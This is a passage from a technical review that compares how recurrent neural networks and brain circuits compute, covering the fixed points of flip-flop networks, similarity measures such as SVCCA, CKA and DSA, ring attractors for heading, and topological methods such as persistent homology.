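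They also analysed recordings from the frontal cortex and striatum of four rats that listened to clicks from both sides and turned towards the side with more of them. An earlier analysis of the same experiment had estimated when a rat commits to its choice. After that moment, the fitted recurrence became stronger and the effect of the clicks became weaker. A measure of how strongly inputs can move the state, based on $K$, fell by a median of 48%. This fits a change from gathering evidence to holding a decision. But the fit used the clicks played by the loudspeakers as its input, and the signal that reached the frontal cortex had already passed through other areas. As in the example with the upstream signal, the recurrence that the method assigns to the recorded areas may partly belong to those earlier ones.

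Huang and colleagues name two more limits of the method. It assumes that the input adds to the activity, so it may misrepresent an input that multiplies the activity. It also works poorly when the input is synchronised with the network's state or is a linear function of that state. Such feedback is common when a network controls its environment. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) applies the method to echo state networks, whose recurrent weights stay fixed while training adjusts other parts of the system. The input in that study includes the agent's previous action and reward as well as its current observation. The action depends on the network's earlier state, so some of the input that the fit treats as external comes from the network itself.

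## Memory networks with the same fixed points and different shapes

The three decision models followed the same average path under different rules. By contrast, when networks are trained to remember several bits at once, the states form different shapes in different networks, but the fixed points that hold the memories seem to be arranged in the same way.

### Eight resting points and the saddles between them

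The three-bit flip-flop is a memory task with three input channels and three outputs. Each channel is silent except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1. Each output has to hold the value of the latest pulse on its own channel and ignore the other two. David Sussillo and Omri Barak used the task in 2013 to work out how trained recurrent networks store information. Maheswaranathan and colleagues adopted it for their population study, with trials of 100 steps and a 5% chance of a flip at each step.

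Three copies of the switch $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ solve the task with input weights of 3, which make the pulses strong enough to flip the switches. Each switch has three fixed points, so the three together have 3³ = 27. The eight stable ones are the corners of a cube, one for each combination of three bits.

| Position on the cube | Number | Unstable directions | Where a small random push leads |
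|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 8 | 0 | Back to the same corner |
| Midpoints of edges | 12 | 1 | To either end of the edge, half the time each |
| Centres of faces | 6 | 2 | To any of the face's four corners, a quarter of the time each |
| Centre of the cube | 1 | 3 | To any of the eight corners, an eighth of the time each |

A pulse that contradicts a stored bit pushes the state along an edge of the cube, past the saddle in the middle, and the flow field carries it to the next corner. A pulse that repeats the stored bit pushes the state slightly outwards, and it returns to its corner.

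A trained network spreads the three bits over all its units, so its cube lies at an angle in a space of many dimensions. The cube need not contain exactly these 27 points, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same kinds of fixed point in a typical network. It had eight stable fixed points for the eight possible outputs, and unstable ones with one, two or three unstable directions that route the state between the stable points.

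### A square and a rectangle

With two bits the cube becomes a square. In continuous time, a network with resting points at (±1, ±1) can follow

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 - x_1^3, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 - x_2^3,$$

with pulses that shift the matching coordinate by 2 in either direction. A second network has its resting points at (±1, ±3):

$$\dot y_1 = y_1 - y_1^3, \qquad \dot y_2 = y_2 - \tfrac{1}{9}\,y_2^3,$$

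and its pulses shift $y_1$ by 2 and $y_2$ by 6. The linear map $y_1 = x_1$, $y_2 = 3x_2$ turns the first network into the second, because $\dot y_2 = 3\dot x_2 = 3x_2 - 3x_2^3 = y_2 - y_2^3/9$. It also matches the pulses. The networks are therefore conjugate. Small deviations from a resting point shrink at rate 2 in both.

CCA between the two sets of resting points is 1, while linear CKA is 0.78, as in the earlier example of a stretched square. For a stretch by any factor $s$,

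$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1 + s^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + s^4}}.$$

CKA falls towards a lower limit of 0.71 as $s$ grows. With three bits and one stretched direction, the limit is 0.58. Two networks may therefore have a CKA that looks fairly high even when their shapes differ as much as a stretch allows.

A third network has no flow field, so its state stays where it is until a pulse shifts it by 2. On trials where every pulse reverses a stored bit, this network visits the same four states as the square network in the same order, so CKA between them is 1. The third network therefore scores as more similar to the square network than the rectangular one does, although it works differently. DSA would also fail to distinguish the two networks on these trials, because their recordings are identical. Telling them apart requires trials with repeated pulses. A pulse that repeats a stored +1 moves the third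 network from 1 to 3, where it stays, whereas the square network returns to 1.

### A population of 2,880 networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues asked which properties of a trained network depend on the modeller's choices and which follow from the task. If a property follows from the task, we should expect a model and a brain to share it, so the match gives little evidence about the brain's particular circuit.

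They trained four kinds of network. The simplest, the vanilla network, passes a weighted sum of its previous state and its input through a fixed function $f$. The other three have gates, which are extra learned signals between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state survives. In the update-gate network, for example,

$$h_t = g_t \cdot h_{t-1} + (1 - g_t)\cdot c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the state that a vanilla network would compute and the multiplication runs unit by unit. A unit whose gate is close to 1 holds its value. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds a second gate, and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate memory vector next to its output vector.

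For each of the four kinds of network, they used two choices of $f$, tanh and the rectifier ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. They also used three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, which gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 96 configurations. They tuned the training settings for each configuration and then trained it from 30 random starting points, which makes 2,880 networks per task. All the networks they kept for analysis reached a low error.

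To compare shapes, they gave the networks the same inputs and defined the distance between two networks as one minus their mean SVCCA correlation. They then placed the networks on a two-dimensional map with similar ones close together. On the flip-flop task every architecture traced out a rough cube, yet the map showed separate clusters for the architectures and for the two choices of $f$. Using CKA instead of SVCCA led to the same conclusion.

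The SVCCA result reflects more than a linear stretch like the one that turns the square into the rectangle. CCA would have been 1 if the networks had differed only by a linear map, so their cubes must also differ in their bends, in extra directions, or in which directions survive SVCCA's cutoff. Some of this follows directly from the equations. The activities of a vanilla ReLU network can't be negative, and the state of an LSTM contains two numbers per unit because it includes both its hidden and cell vectors. Clusters on a map show that a difference is systematic, but they don't show that it is large.

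When they instead compared the graphs of fixed points described earlier, the architectures and the choices of $f$ were mixed together on the resulting map.

The three switches show roughly how large a difference this method can detect. If two networks both behave exactly as in the table above, the distance between their estimated graphs will still be about 0.48 because of chance variation in the 100 pushes at each point. If one saddle in one network sends 80% of the pushes to one end of its edge instead of 50%, the true distance is 0.42, which is easy to miss because it is smaller than the distance from chance alone. If a saddle leads to an entirely different pair of corners, the true distance is 1. The method can therefore find a saddle that connects the wrong memories, but it is much less sensitive to one that splits the pushes unevenly.

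### Sine waves

In the second task, the network received a constant input $x$ between 0 and 1 and had to produce a sine wave with frequency $\omega = 0.04x + 0.01$. LSTMs with ReLU did not train well on it, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues left them out. In all the other networks, the state moved around a circle. Each frequency had its own circle, and the circles were stacked along a third dimension. SVCCA again separated the networks by architecture and by $f$.

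For each input, the researchers found one fixed point, in the middle of the circle. The Jacobian there had a pair of complex eigenvalues $r e^{\pm i\theta}$ with $r$ slightly above 1. Such a pair rotates a small deviation from the fixed point by $\theta$ at each step and multiplies its size by $r$. If $\theta = 0.19$ and $r = 1.01$, the deviation completes a turn in about 33 steps and grows by 1% per step, until the nonlinearity stops the growth and the state settles on the circle. The angle agreed well with the frequency the network had to produce.

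The graphs of fixed points showed no grouping by architecture or by $f$, but they could hardly differ because every network had a single fixed point for each frequency. The eigenvalues are more informative and showed small differences. The frequency predicted by the linear approximation deviated from the required one by an amount that depended systematically on the architecture. The networks evidently rely to different degrees on the nonlinear part of their rules to produce the required frequency.

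### Running totals

The third task was context-dependent integration. For 30 steps, the network received two noisy streams of numbers and a constant signal indicating which stream was relevant, and it had to output that stream's running total. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a row of fixed points for each context in every architecture. Each row approximates a line attractor that holds the total.

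The networks again clustered by architecture and by $f$ under SVCCA. To compare the fixed points, the researchers built a graph for each network that linked each point to its nearest neighbours. These graphs clustered by $f$ but not strongly by architecture, so on this task even the coarse arrangement of the fixed points varied with a modelling choice.

A closer look at the linear approximation revealed another difference. The Jacobian at a fixed point can be written as a sum over patterns of activity, or modes, and a brief input $b$ then leaves after $t$ steps

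$$J^t b = \sum_a \lambda_a^t\,(\ell_a^\top b)\,r_a.$$

The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the input enters mode $a$, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the pattern of activity that carries it. The eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ determines how much remains after each step. Over 30 steps, a mode with eigenvalue 1 keeps all of its input, one with 0.99 keeps 74%, and one with 0.9 keeps 4%.

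Vanilla networks had a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks had many eigenvalues near 1. The researchers removed modes one at a time, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and checked how well the remaining ones integrated an input of size 1. One mode was enough for the vanilla networks to integrate the input, but the gated networks used a larger number.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe this as essentially the same strategy carried out in different numbers of dimensions. That fairly describes how the total reaches the output, but the networks would not be conjugate if the eigenvalues were exactly 1. Ten such modes would give the linear approximation a ten-dimensional set of resting states, and no continuous and reversible relabelling turns a line into a ten-dimensional space. If the extra eigenvalues are slightly below 1, the extra modes eventually fade, and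 whether the difference matters depends on the length of the trial.

### Untrained networks that score as similar

Results on the integration task also give reason for caution about SVCCA. Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the task's inputs to untrained vanilla networks and compared them with trained ones. In one example, a trained tanh network correlated more strongly with each of two untrained networks, one tanh and one ReLU, than with a trained ReLU network. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average closer to each other than to tanh networks.

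The two trained networks can do the task and the untrained ones cannot, so a high score here has little to do with what the networks compute. One likely reason is that all the networks receive the same input, which leaves a trace in their states whether or not they process it usefully. For example, the input might be a constant $u$ on each trial, with positive and negative values equally common. A perfect integrator then holds $ut$ at step $t$. A leaky unit that loses half its activity at every step holds $2u(1 - 0.5^t)$, which levels off within a few steps. Over 30 steps the correlation between the two is 0.89. The leaky unit retains almost nothing from more than a few steps earlier, but its state still reflects the sign and size of the input, which accounts for most of the correlation.

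Inputs that change sign within a trial would lower the score, because the integrator would then hold a total that the leaky unit had lost. Untrained networks are also a useful baseline for any measure of shape, because if they score as high as trained networks, the score cannot be evidence of a shared computation.

### The same networks under DSA

Ostrow and colleagues repeated the flip-flop comparison with DSA. They trained networks with 50 units, varying the architecture, the choice of $f$, the learning rate and the random starting point. They kept the 240 networks with a mean squared error below 0.05 and ran them all on the same 64 input sequences.

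The first three principal components, the directions with the most variance, accounted for 95.9% of it on average. The researchers kept the first ten, added 75 delays and fitted a next-step rule of rank 100 to each network. They then computed the distance between every pair of networks, once with Procrustes on the condition averages and once with DSA.

The networks clustered by architecture and by $f$ under Procrustes, as they had under SVCCA, but intermingled under DSA, with distances close to zero. To test this without relying on a map, Ostrow and colleagues trained one linear classifier to identify a network's architecture from its distances to the others, and another to identify $f$. On held-out networks, both classifiers were accurate with Procrustes distances but did little better than chance with DSA distances.

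Part of this contrast could come from a difference in preprocessing. DSA scales its coordinates to equal variance before it fits the rule, which removes stretching. A square and a rectangle would therefore differ under Procrustes but could match under DSA, even if DSA did not compare dynamics. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because SVCCA also removes stretching and still separated the architectures in the 2019 result.

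Ostrow and colleagues used the sine-wave task to check which parts of DSA are necessary. They compared one GRU and one vanilla network trained on the task, using angular distances that run from 0 to π. They applied Procrustes to the states, Procrustes to states with delays, DSA without delays, and full DSA. They also compared the networks' power spectra, which describe how strongly each frequency is present but not how the states are arranged, and found a distance of 1.41, or about 81 degrees. Only full DSA rated the two networks as highly similar.

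The delays matter here because a linear rule needs two dimensions for each frequency it can produce, so a rule for a three-dimensional state can sustain only one oscillation. The trained networks produce many frequencies, on circles that lie close together in a few dimensions. Stacking past states adds the coordinates that a single linear rule needs to reproduce all these frequencies.

Still, the experiment compared only one pair of networks, which the researchers already believed were equivalent. Full DSA gave the expected answer and its reduced versions did not, but a measure that rated every pair as similar would also have passed. A second pair with known differences would have made the test more convincing, although DSA did separate the three decision models.

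### How strong the evidence for universality is

Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the arrangement of fixed points often appears universal across architectures, but the evidence supports the more cautious wording in their discussion, "hints of universality".

The selection of networks is one reason for caution. The researchers discarded flip-flop networks that had a different number of fixed points. These made up less than 10% of the population, which could be as many as 287 networks. Conjugate systems always have the same number of fixed points, so the discarded networks were the most likely exceptions to universality, and removing them made the rest look more uniform. However, some of them may have had ordinary dynamics and been miscounted, because the numerical search can miss a fixed point and also accepts points where the state is only moving very slowly.

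The graph also omits much of a network's behavior. Reducing the switch's recurrent weight from 2 to 1.5 leaves the graph unchanged, because the switch still has two stable points with an unstable one between them. But a small deviation from a stable point now keeps 39% of its size at each step instead of 17%. The pulse needed to flip the switch also drops from about 1.9 to about 1.3, so a pulse of 1.6 would flip the switch only at the lower weight. The graph shows neither change because the researchers compute it with the pulses turned off and record only where the state ends up.

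DSA should respond to the speed of settling, so its near-zero distances add some evidence. That evidence is not fully independent, because Ostrow and colleagues cite the 2019 study as the reason for calling the result correct. There is also reason to expect small distances on this task, because a flip-flop network spends most of its time at rest between pulses. A rule that leaves the state unchanged therefore predicts the next state well in any network that holds its memories. The pulses are the informative part, but DSA has no access to the input. Godara and colleagues have since built systems on which DSA gives the wrong answer in both directions.

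### Removing the fixed points without changing the output

A direct test of how much a small distance can hide comes from Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. They started from a trained flip-flop network with weights $\theta_0$ and looked for other weights that produce the same outputs. They measured the change in output by

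$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2,$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for the input sequence $x$. A small change $\delta$ in the weights raises $L$ by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Directions in which $H$ is almost zero leave the output nearly unchanged. The method takes a small step in such a direction, corrects the remaining error by gradient descent, and repeats. It recomputes $H$ whenever the approximation has become too poor.

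Each of the five starting networks had 64 tanh units and therefore more than 4,000 recurrent weights. The curvature was concentrated in roughly 23 directions, which left a great deal of freedom to vary the weights. All five networks had the usual eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube.

When the steps went in random flat directions, the eight fixed points disappeared. In the network that Huang and colleagues examined at the end of such a walk, the state kept moving without input but stayed within one of eight separate regions, one for each memory. The movement was mostly in directions orthogonal to the output weights, so the output stayed constant. Every network along the walk solved the task with accuracy above 0.999.

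Measured by either CKA or DSA, these random walks ended about as far from their starting network as independently trained networks are from one another. A DSA distance typical of two trained flip-flop networks therefore doesn't rule out that one of them has lost its fixed points. This weakens the inference from a small DSA distance to a shared set of fixed points, although the networks and settings differed from those of the 2023 experiment.

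Whether the change amounts to a new mechanism depends on the level of description. The altered network still keeps eight memories in eight separate regions of its state space, and pulses still move it between them. A diagram with one node per region may therefore look much like the original network's. But the corners no longer have fixed points to match, so the two networks differ there when compared by fixed points, as in the 2019 study.

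Huang and colleagues also steered the walks to maximize either the CKA distance or the DSA distance. These walks changed the number of fixed points and moved much further from the original network by both measures, while changing the weights less. The resulting networks had weaknesses that ordinary trials did not reveal. The network steered by CKA recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its state, and the one steered by DSA gradually lost its memories during long pauses.

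### Whether the task or the training produces the cube

If solutions without fixed points are so close by, the task alone cannot explain why ordinary training keeps producing the cube. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, looked for the cause in training. They first trained 40 vanilla tanh networks in the standard way, using ten random starting points at each of four initial weight scales. The standard flip-flop solution was the familiar cube with saddles along its edges, and a linear map could perfectly predict any standard network's activity from any other's.

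When the architecture and $f$ stay fixed, networks trained from different random starting points have shapes that differ only by a linear map. The bends that separated the networks under SVCCA in the 2019 maps are therefore more likely to come from the equations of the different architectures than from chance differences in training.

Qian and Pehlevan then trained another network with an added penalty that increased with how well its activity could linearly predict that of a standard network. They excluded the directions that drive the output, since activity along these must be similar in all successful networks. The penalised network solved the task almost as well, with slight but visible errors in its output, but none of its fixed points stabilised any of the eight memories. Its state instead oscillated around unstable points. A further network, penalised for resembling either of the first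 two, had an unstable fixed point at each corner. It made somewhat smaller errors than the standard networks when the noise was strong.

DSA placed both penalised networks far from the standard ones, which shows that it can detect a different solution to this task when the difference is large. The 2023 flip-flop experiment lacked this control. Together with the random walks, the result suggests that DSA is sensitive to some departures from the cube but not others.

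A later analysis explains why ordinary training might favour resting states. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear network that has to reproduce a number after a delay $\tau$. In the simplest case a single mode with recurrent weight $\alpha$ and input weight $b$ stores the number, and activity decays at rate $1 - \alpha$. To get the right output the input weight must be $b = e^{(1-\alpha)\tau}$, so the sum of the squared weights is

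$$\alpha^2 + e^{2(1-\alpha)\tau}.$$

For a delay of 3, this is 403 without recurrence and about 2 when $\alpha$ is just below 1. Holding the number almost constant takes much smaller weights than letting it fade from a huge starting value. Qian and Pehlevan show that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent from small initial weights finds a solution of this kind even without an explicit penalty. If the aim is instead to keep activity low, the best networks pass the number along a chain of activity patterns and amplify it just before it is needed.

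All 96 configurations in the 2019 study penalised large weights, so although the networks varied in architecture, size and $f$, they were all pushed towards the same kind of solution. The study can show that the arrangement of fixed points is robust to the choice of architecture under standard training. It is weaker evidence that the task requires this arrangement, and weaker still that a brain would use it, since a brain learns differently and must also limit its activity.

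Newer work with standard training has largely confirmed the flip-flop result. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) studied networks that follow a different linear rule in each region of state space. On two-bit and three-bit tasks, its retrained networks again had stable memory states with saddles between them, and pulses moved the state from one memory to another by way of the saddles. Networks with more nonlinear units generally made fewer errors but passed through more regions. Removing nonlinear units and retraining recovered a minimal version of this structure more reliably, usually with a higher error.

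The result does not extend to every memory task. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) trained networks to keep track of an angle and found that the arrangement of fixed points varied a lot between them. The ideal solution would be a continuous ring of fixed points, which trained networks can approximate with a ring of separate fixed points or with a slow cycle that has no fixed points on it. A flip-flop has only eight values to store, so eight stable points fit it exactly, whereas an angle has infinitely many values and networks can approximate the ring in qualitatively different ways. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) also found several types of solution for each of its tasks, and further differences once the networks had to extrapolate.

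## A ring of states that is bent, and a ring that is cut

The ring attractor is the standard model of how an animal remembers the direction it is facing. Ostrow and colleagues used a ring attractor for two further tests of DSA. In the first, they bent the ring of states but kept the dynamics the same. In the second, they cut the ring open, which changes the dynamics.

### A bump that can rest at any angle

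A network can represent heading with neurons arranged in a circle, each with its own preferred heading. Every neuron excites its neighbours and inhibits the others, so activity gathers in a single bump whose position represents the heading. If the connection between two neurons depends only on how far apart they are, no position on the circle is special, and a bump that can rest at one angle can rest at any other. In state space these resting states form a closed loop.

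This bump can hold a heading but cannot update it when the animal turns. Khona and Fiete (2021) describe the usual remedy in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, which is to couple two copies of the ring, one with its connections shifted slightly clockwise and the other slightly anticlockwise. Either copy alone would keep its bump moving round the ring forever, but when they are coupled the opposing shifts cancel and the bump stays still. When the animal turns, a signal strengthens one copy relative to the other, and the bump moves round at a speed that matches the turn.

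The evidence for such circuits is unusually good. *A dynamical system approach to modeling neural network activity in Drosophila orientation* (Ismail and Ambrosio, 2026) models the fruit fly's compass, where the bump moves around a ring-shaped region. Khona and Fiete report that the states of the rodent head-direction network form a one-dimensional ring, and that states that stray from the ring return to it. The ring is the same in waking and in REM sleep, when the animal can't see its surroundings and so they can't hold the states in place.

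### Bending the ring

Ostrow and colleagues simulated ring networks of 100 to 250 neurons with the two-copy design. A constant input made the bump turn at a roughly constant speed, with some noise. After the simulation they passed each neuron's synaptic activation $s$ through a sigmoid,

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta s}},$$

and compared the resulting activities $r$ for steepness values $\beta$ from 0.1 to 4.

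When $\beta$ is small, the sigmoid is close to the straight line $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\beta s}{4}$, which only shifts and shrinks the ring. When $\beta$ is large, most neurons are either almost off or almost fully on, and the bump becomes narrow, which bends the ring out of its plane. The principal components of a turning bump come in pairs, one pair for the wave that fits once around the ring, one for the wave that fits twice, and so on. A bump shaped like a cosine needs only the first pair, while a narrow bump needs many. In Ostrow and colleagues' simulations, the share of the variance in the first two components fell from 99% to about 30% (the final figure is nearer 40% in their supplement). For a bump with sharp edges that covers a seventh of the ring, this share is 31%.

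The bend in the sharp bump's ring also lowers its shape scores against the ring of a cosine bump. Linear CKA between the two rings is 0.69, and RSA with Euclidean distances and rank correlation gives 0.80 for 36 evenly spaced headings. The distance between two cosine bumps keeps growing until their headings are opposite, while the distance between two narrow bumps stops growing once they no longer overlap.

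Ostrow and colleagues measured each bent ring's distance from the ring at $\beta = 0.1$. The Procrustes distance changed with the bending, while DSA stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. They report a standard deviation of 0.0175 for DSA, taken over all trials and values of $\beta$, and 0.13 for Procrustes, taken over the trials at each value. These figures describe different kinds of spread, so their ratio does not measure how much more sensitive Procrustes is to bending.

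Every bent ring is the same simulated activity passed through a sigmoid. The sigmoid is continuous and reversible, so the dynamics match by construction, and any large distance would be a false negative. But a score that depended only on the speed of turning would also have passed this test. The test also does not show that DSA would give a small distance between two separate networks whose weights produce bumps of different widths.

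The settings probably helped too. Because DSA equalises the variance of its coordinates, a wave with 1% of the variance counts as much as one with 90%. With 10 delays, the 100 to 250 neurons give 1,000 to 2,500 coordinates, and the fit kept 1,000 of them. A fit with a much lower rank might drop the weak waves of the flat ring but keep the same waves in the bent one, where they are strong. The result also does not carry over to every bend, as the counterexamples of Godara and colleagues show.

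In a further test, Ostrow and colleagues changed the rule itself by adding a nonlinearity to the line attractor from the decision models, giving $\dot x = A\tanh(\beta x)$ plus input and noise. Procrustes distance again grew with the difference in $\beta$, while DSA stayed flat. They describe the line as becoming S-shaped, but in their equation the resting states without input lie on the straight line $x_2 = 0$ for every $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ changes the speed of return to that line, because small deviations from it shrink at rate $\beta$. The systems are conjugate if the relabelling only has to be continuous, so a small DSA distance is defensible, but it is still surprising because DSA should respond to speed.

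### Cutting the ring

For the second manipulation, Ostrow and colleagues removed a row of $c$ neighbouring neurons. Neurons in the intact network connect to others up to $l$ places away, so removing $l$ neurons leaves no connection across the gap. They describe the state of the ring by

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{c}{l},$$

which is 1 for the intact ring and 0 for a complete cut. They added neurons beforehand to make up for the ones they removed, so that the final networks had 200 to 300 neurons whatever the cut. A constant input would have driven the bump to one end of the line and trapped it there, so they used an input of fixed strength whose sign flipped at random.

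DSA distances from the fully cut network stayed near zero as $\alpha$ rose, then jumped almost to $\pi/2$ at about $\alpha = 0.9$. Ostrow and colleagues count every network with $\alpha$ below 1 as a line and attribute the early jump to noise. But the bump may be able to cross the gap at $\alpha = 0.9$, because the gap is only a tenth as wide as the reach of the connections, so most of the connections that bridge it survive. If it can, the network still works as a ring and the jump in DSA distance is correctly placed.

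The height of the jump is harder to explain. An angular distance of $\pi/2$ means that the two fitted matrices are orthogonal even after the best rotation. Yet away from the cut, both networks hold their bump in the same way. A rule that barely changes the state from one step to the next has a matrix close to the identity, and the angle between two such matrices is small. Something else in the fits must have changed abruptly, so the jump is better evidence of where the networks differ than of how much they differ.

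Ostrow and colleagues plotted Procrustes distance alongside DSA but discussed only the DSA results. There is little reason to expect a distance between shapes to jump when the ends of the line join, because the arc straightens gradually as more neurons are removed.

Neither experiment shows whether DSA was responding to the ring of states or to the flow on it. Bending preserved both. Cutting opened the ring and stopped the bump from going all the way round, so it changed both. To separate the two, we need systems that have the same set of states but different flows.

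### Three systems on one circle

*Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories* (2016) reduces the ring attractor to two variables, the overall activity $r$ and the angle $\theta$. The activity returns to a fixed level $r_0$, which keeps the state on a circle:

$$\tau_r\,\dot r = r_0 - r.$$

We can combine this equation with three different rules for the angle:

$$\dot\theta = 0, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\theta = u(t).$$

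Under the first rule, the state can stay at any point on the circle, like the bump in a single symmetric ring. Under the second, it moves around the circle at a constant rate, like the bump in a single shifted copy. Under the third, it moves only when an input drives it, like the bump in the coupled pair.

All three systems have the same circle of states, but their flows differ. The first circle consists entirely of fixed points and the second has none, so these two systems cannot be conjugate. Two rotations of the circle are conjugate exactly when their angles are equal or opposite (cited in Dłotko, Lipiński and Signerska-Rynkowska, 2023, *Testing topological conjugacy of time series*).

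DSA follows this rule in the simplest case, where the fit keeps only the two coordinates of the circle. The fitted matrix is then a rotation by the angle covered in one time step, and the angular distance between two systems is the difference between their angles, with opposite directions of rotation counted as the same. This distance depends on the time step. For example, a circle that turns once in 10 seconds, sampled every 0.1 seconds, covers 3.6 degrees per step, so its distance from the resting circle is 0.063, a size that counted as a match in the bending experiment.

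With a constant input $u = \omega$, the third system follows the same path as the second. If both also have the same noise, their trials have the same statistics, and no measure that uses only the recordings can tell them apart. If the input stops after one full turn of 10 seconds, the third system stops where it is, while the second keeps moving and is on the opposite side of the circle 5 seconds later. If we record for 10 seconds after the input stops, linear CKA over the whole 20 seconds falls from 1 to 0.32. A measure of shape can therefore detect the difference, as long as the recording includes time after the input stops and the measure pairs samples by time.

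The bending experiment had no such pause. The constant input kept the bump turning throughout, so the recordings looked like those of a system that turns by itself. They did not capture the defining property of a ring attractor, which is that the bump can rest at any angle.

A network's states can form a circle even without recurrent dynamics. Khona and Fiete point out that inputs that vary in only a few ways can confine the states to a simple shape, whether or not the network's own connections would. They therefore recommend testing for attractors without inputs that could hold the activity in particular states, and they treat the persistence of the same states across conditions, including sleep, as the decisive evidence. Smoothing responses over time can also mislead. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes a head-direction memory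 built from two pairs of oscillators. The oscillators never rest, but after smoothing, the memory's bump is indistinguishable from that of a ring attractor.

### Rings that are only nearly continuous

Real networks are unlikely to have an exact ring of fixed points, because almost any small change in the weights destroys it. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* uses a theorem about slow dynamics to show that a closed loop survives near the original ring, and still attracts nearby states, if the change is small enough and the state returns to the ring fast enough. The flow on the loop is no longer zero everywhere, so the loop either contains separate fixed points or is a slow cycle, the two approximations described earlier.

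In a six-neuron model of the fly's compass, random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 fixed points on the loop. Among the trained networks, a ring of separate fixed points was the most common solution.

None of these systems is conjugate to an exact ring attractor, but their drift may be too slow to matter. The average error in the remembered angle after a time $t$ is at most $t$ times the top speed on the loop. If the state never drifts faster than 0.1 degrees per second, it moves by no more than 1 degree in 10 seconds. Dłotko and colleagues note that, in general, an infinitesimal change can destroy conjugacy while leaving finite recordings almost the same. A strict comparison of flows would therefore separate networks that remember equally well for as long as an animal needs. The loop of states survives these changes, so it is a more stable basis for comparison, though it reveals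 less about the dynamics.

### Looking for holes in a set of states

Persistent homology finds loops like these in a finite sample of states. We place a ball around every sampled state and let the balls grow. Neighbouring balls soon overlap and form a ring with a hole in the middle, and later they fill the hole. A hole that lasts over a wide range of radii probably belongs to the underlying shape, while one that fills almost at once is probably an accident of sampling. For 12 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the hole appears when the balls reach a radius of 0.26 and disappears at 1.

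The method recognises a loop however it is bent, provided that distant parts of it don't come close together. It is less decisive about a cut. If a densely sampled circle has a gap of $g$ degrees, with $g$ below 180, the growing balls bridge the gap at a radius of $\sin(g/2)$, so the hole lasts for

$$1 - \sin\!\left(\frac{g}{2}\right).$$

The lifespan shrinks steadily as the gap widens, without a sudden drop when the circle first opens. It is 0.91 for a gap of 10 degrees, 0.5 for 60 degrees, and 0.13 for 120 degrees. Ostrow and colleagues applied persistent homology to their cut networks and found that the data became more ring-like as $\alpha$ increased.

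Finding the holes in each network's states separately does not show whether two networks place the same inputs at corresponding points on the loop. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes representation topology divergence, a score computed by building shapes from both networks' distances between the same inputs and adding up the lifespans of the loops. The divergence between trained models correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed, although the survey calls for more experiments.

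### Comparing neighbours instead of distances

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, adapt RSA to the same purpose. They start from the usual table of distances $d_{ij}$ and flatten both ends of the scale:

$$\mathrm{GT}(d_{ij}) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d_{ij} \le l \\[2pt] \dfrac{d_{ij} - l}{u - l} & \text{if } l < d_{ij} < u \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } d_{ij} \ge u \end{cases}$$

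Here $l$ and $u$ are two thresholds, unrelated to the connection length and the input above. Small distances become 0 because noise may dominate them, and large ones become 1 because once two responses are easy to tell apart, extra distance makes little difference. When the thresholds are close together, the table records little more than which responses are neighbours.

This removes the effect of the bend in the earlier example. Two of the 36 headings count as neighbours if they are at most 20 degrees apart, which selects the closest 11% of pairs. The cosine bump and the narrow bump then give identical tables, whereas ordinary RSA gave them a score of 0.80.

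A second version replaces each distance with the length of the shortest path through neighbouring responses. Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate it with 40 points on a figure of eight. Pulling the two strands slightly apart where they cross turns the figure's two holes into one. Ordinary distances hardly change, but many shortest paths become longer because they can no longer switch strands at the crossing. The drawback is that each path runs through other sampled responses, so adding or dropping a stimulus can change the distance between the responses to two others.

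To see whether the flattened tables lose anything important, Lin and Kriegeskorte tried to identify eight brain regions in each of 24 people from the tables of the other 23. Tables that emphasised neighbours did about as well as tables that kept the full distances. The two kinds also did about equally well at identifying layers across ten copies of an image classifier, except that full distances did better under strong noise. They conclude that topological RSA matches ordinary RSA but does not outperform it, and that its main use is to test hypotheses about topology. Topological RSA can also discard important information. For example, the responses to lines of every orientation may form a loop whether or not the brain represents vertical and horizontal lines more precisely than slanted ones, and only the distances show the difference.

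Neither persistent homology nor topological RSA uses the order of the states. Given the same sampled points on the circle, both return the same result whether the state rests, turns by itself or turns when driven. *Geometric and Topological Inference for Deep Representations of Complex Networks* (Lin, 2022) proposes computing a separate table for every moment to produce a film of how the responses to different inputs move apart or together. This could reveal a ring with a few stable points, where nearby headings gradually merge, but it would not distinguish the three circles. If we start each system at several angles, its states all turn together or all stay still, so the distances between them never change. Lin's method also aligns successive frames to minimise the motion of the whole set, which removes the shared rotation.

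Bauer, Hien and colleagues (2023), in *Cycling Signatures*, bring back part of the flow by attaching to each state $x$ its direction of motion $v$, scaled to length 1. The distance between two states becomes

$$\max\{\,\|x - y\|,\; C\,\|v - w\|\,\},$$

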